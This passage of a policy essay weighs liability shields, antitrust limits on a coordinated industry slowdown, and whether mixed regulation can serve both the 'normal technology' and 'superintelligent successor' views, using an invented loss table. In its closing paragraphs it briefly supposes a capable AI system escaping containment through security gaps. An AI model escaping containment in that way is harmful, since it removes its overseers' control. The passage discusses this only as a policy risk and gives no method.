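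A narrower liability shield would give up less of what liability provides. Congress could exempt certified developers from punitive damages but still require them to compensate victims, and it could withdraw the exemption from any developer that hid something from its reviewers. Fewer companies might volunteer for review in return for this smaller benefit, which is a reason to make review compulsory for the largest ones.

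### An agreement to slow down

On the product view, competition is a check on companies' behavior. On the agent view, it also pushes them to build dangerous systems before their rivals do. If the leading laboratories agreed to slow down, observers might disagree about whether the agreement was a safety measure or a cartel.

Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Coordinating this could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as a deal among competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions only partly protect it. One lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making such a deal at the expense of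 paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Amodei asked the US government in September 2026 for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hawley answered "no, no, no", MeriTalk reports. He doesn't want the companies colluding or writing their own rules.

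Part of this dispute is about conversations that are probably already legal. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement that companies may generally share technical information about cyber threats. But a slowdown requires an agreement on how fast to develop AI or when to release it, which the statement does not necessarily cover.

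A Lawfare article suggests new guidance under which the agencies would weigh the benefits of safety cooperation instead of condemning it outright. That would reassure companies about the government, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. Only Congress could reliably stop their lawsuits.

If Congress is going to legislate anyway, it would do better to set the pace itself. It could require companies to wait before using a new model to build the next one. That law would bind every developer, including any that refused to join an agreement, and companies obeying it would not need to make a deal. Another contributor to Lawfare describes a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government agency and then to the courts. Such a body could act faster than Congress, though critics expect the industry to capture it. Either arrangement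 would meet Hawley's objection better than an exemption, since public officials would have the final say.

### Is compromise worth it?

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that compromise between the two views is "unlikely to work". Transparency needs no compromise because it helps whichever view is right. The measures that would need a compromise conflict with each other. Restricting AI to a few companies may help contain a superintelligence but makes ordinary abuses of power worse, while spreading AI widely reduces those abuses but may make a superintelligence harder to contain.

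Narayanan and Kapoor also don't trust probability estimates to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they contrast AI with huge asteroids, whose risk astronomers can estimate from thousands of small impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Their median was 3%, compared with 0.38% for specialist forecasters. Track records can't show whom to trust, because someone who never gives any event less than a 1% chance will score almost as well as a perfect forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

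They conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied under the essay that, given the same uncertainty, the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. That seems right, and a simple table shows that part of the choice does not depend on the probability. The numbers in it are invented losses, measured against the best policy for each world.

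| Policy | AI stays normal | A successor becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Product rules only | 0 | 100 |
| Agent rules only | 40 | 0 |
| Mixed rules that fit together | 10 | 30 |
| Mixed rules that clash | 35 | 90 |

A consistent combination of the two views might require the largest developers to undergo outside testing, maintain strong security and delay releasing weights, while applying ordinary product law to everyone else. An inconsistent one might let only a few companies train powerful models but allow them to publish the weights. This would have most of the drawbacks of restriction but do little to contain the models.

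If q is the chance of the world in which a successor becomes possible, the expected losses are

**product rules: 100q**

**agent rules: 40(1 − q)**

**mixed rules that fit: 10(1 − q) + 30q.**

The mixture that fits is the best choice whenever q is between 12.5% and 50%, so people whose estimates differ within that range can still agree on it. It also has the smallest worst-case loss, 30 compared with 40 and 100, which is a reason to choose it that doesn't depend on probabilities. The mixture that clashes is worse than either pure policy whenever q is between about 5% and 78%.

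Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the losses are as uncertain as the probabilities. If a successor would do ten times as much damage, the right-hand column would read 1,000, 0 and 300 for the first three policies, and the mixture that fits would be best only when q is between about 1.4% and 9%. Its worst case would also become far worse than that of the agent rules. Product rules would still be best at a q of 0.38%, but the mixture would be best at 3%. Their objection therefore still holds for anyone choosing between these policies, because the experts disagree enough about q to change which policy is best.

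It is less damaging to the choice among mixtures. The mixture that fits costs 10 in the normal world, a quarter of what the full agent rules cost, and removes 70% of the loss in the other world. A mixture with half the cost and half the protection would never beat the better of the two pure policies, whatever the value of q. In general, **a mixture can be the best choice only if its share of the protection is larger than its share of the cost**, however large the losses are.

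So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about compromises that split the difference. Whether a better compromise exists depends on how much partial protection reduces harm. If most escapes come from careless security and rushed testing, a few inexpensive rules for the largest developers could prevent most of the harm. If a capable enough system can escape through a single gap, closing most of the gaps may achieve almost nothing, and even well-matched rules would leave a loss close to 100.
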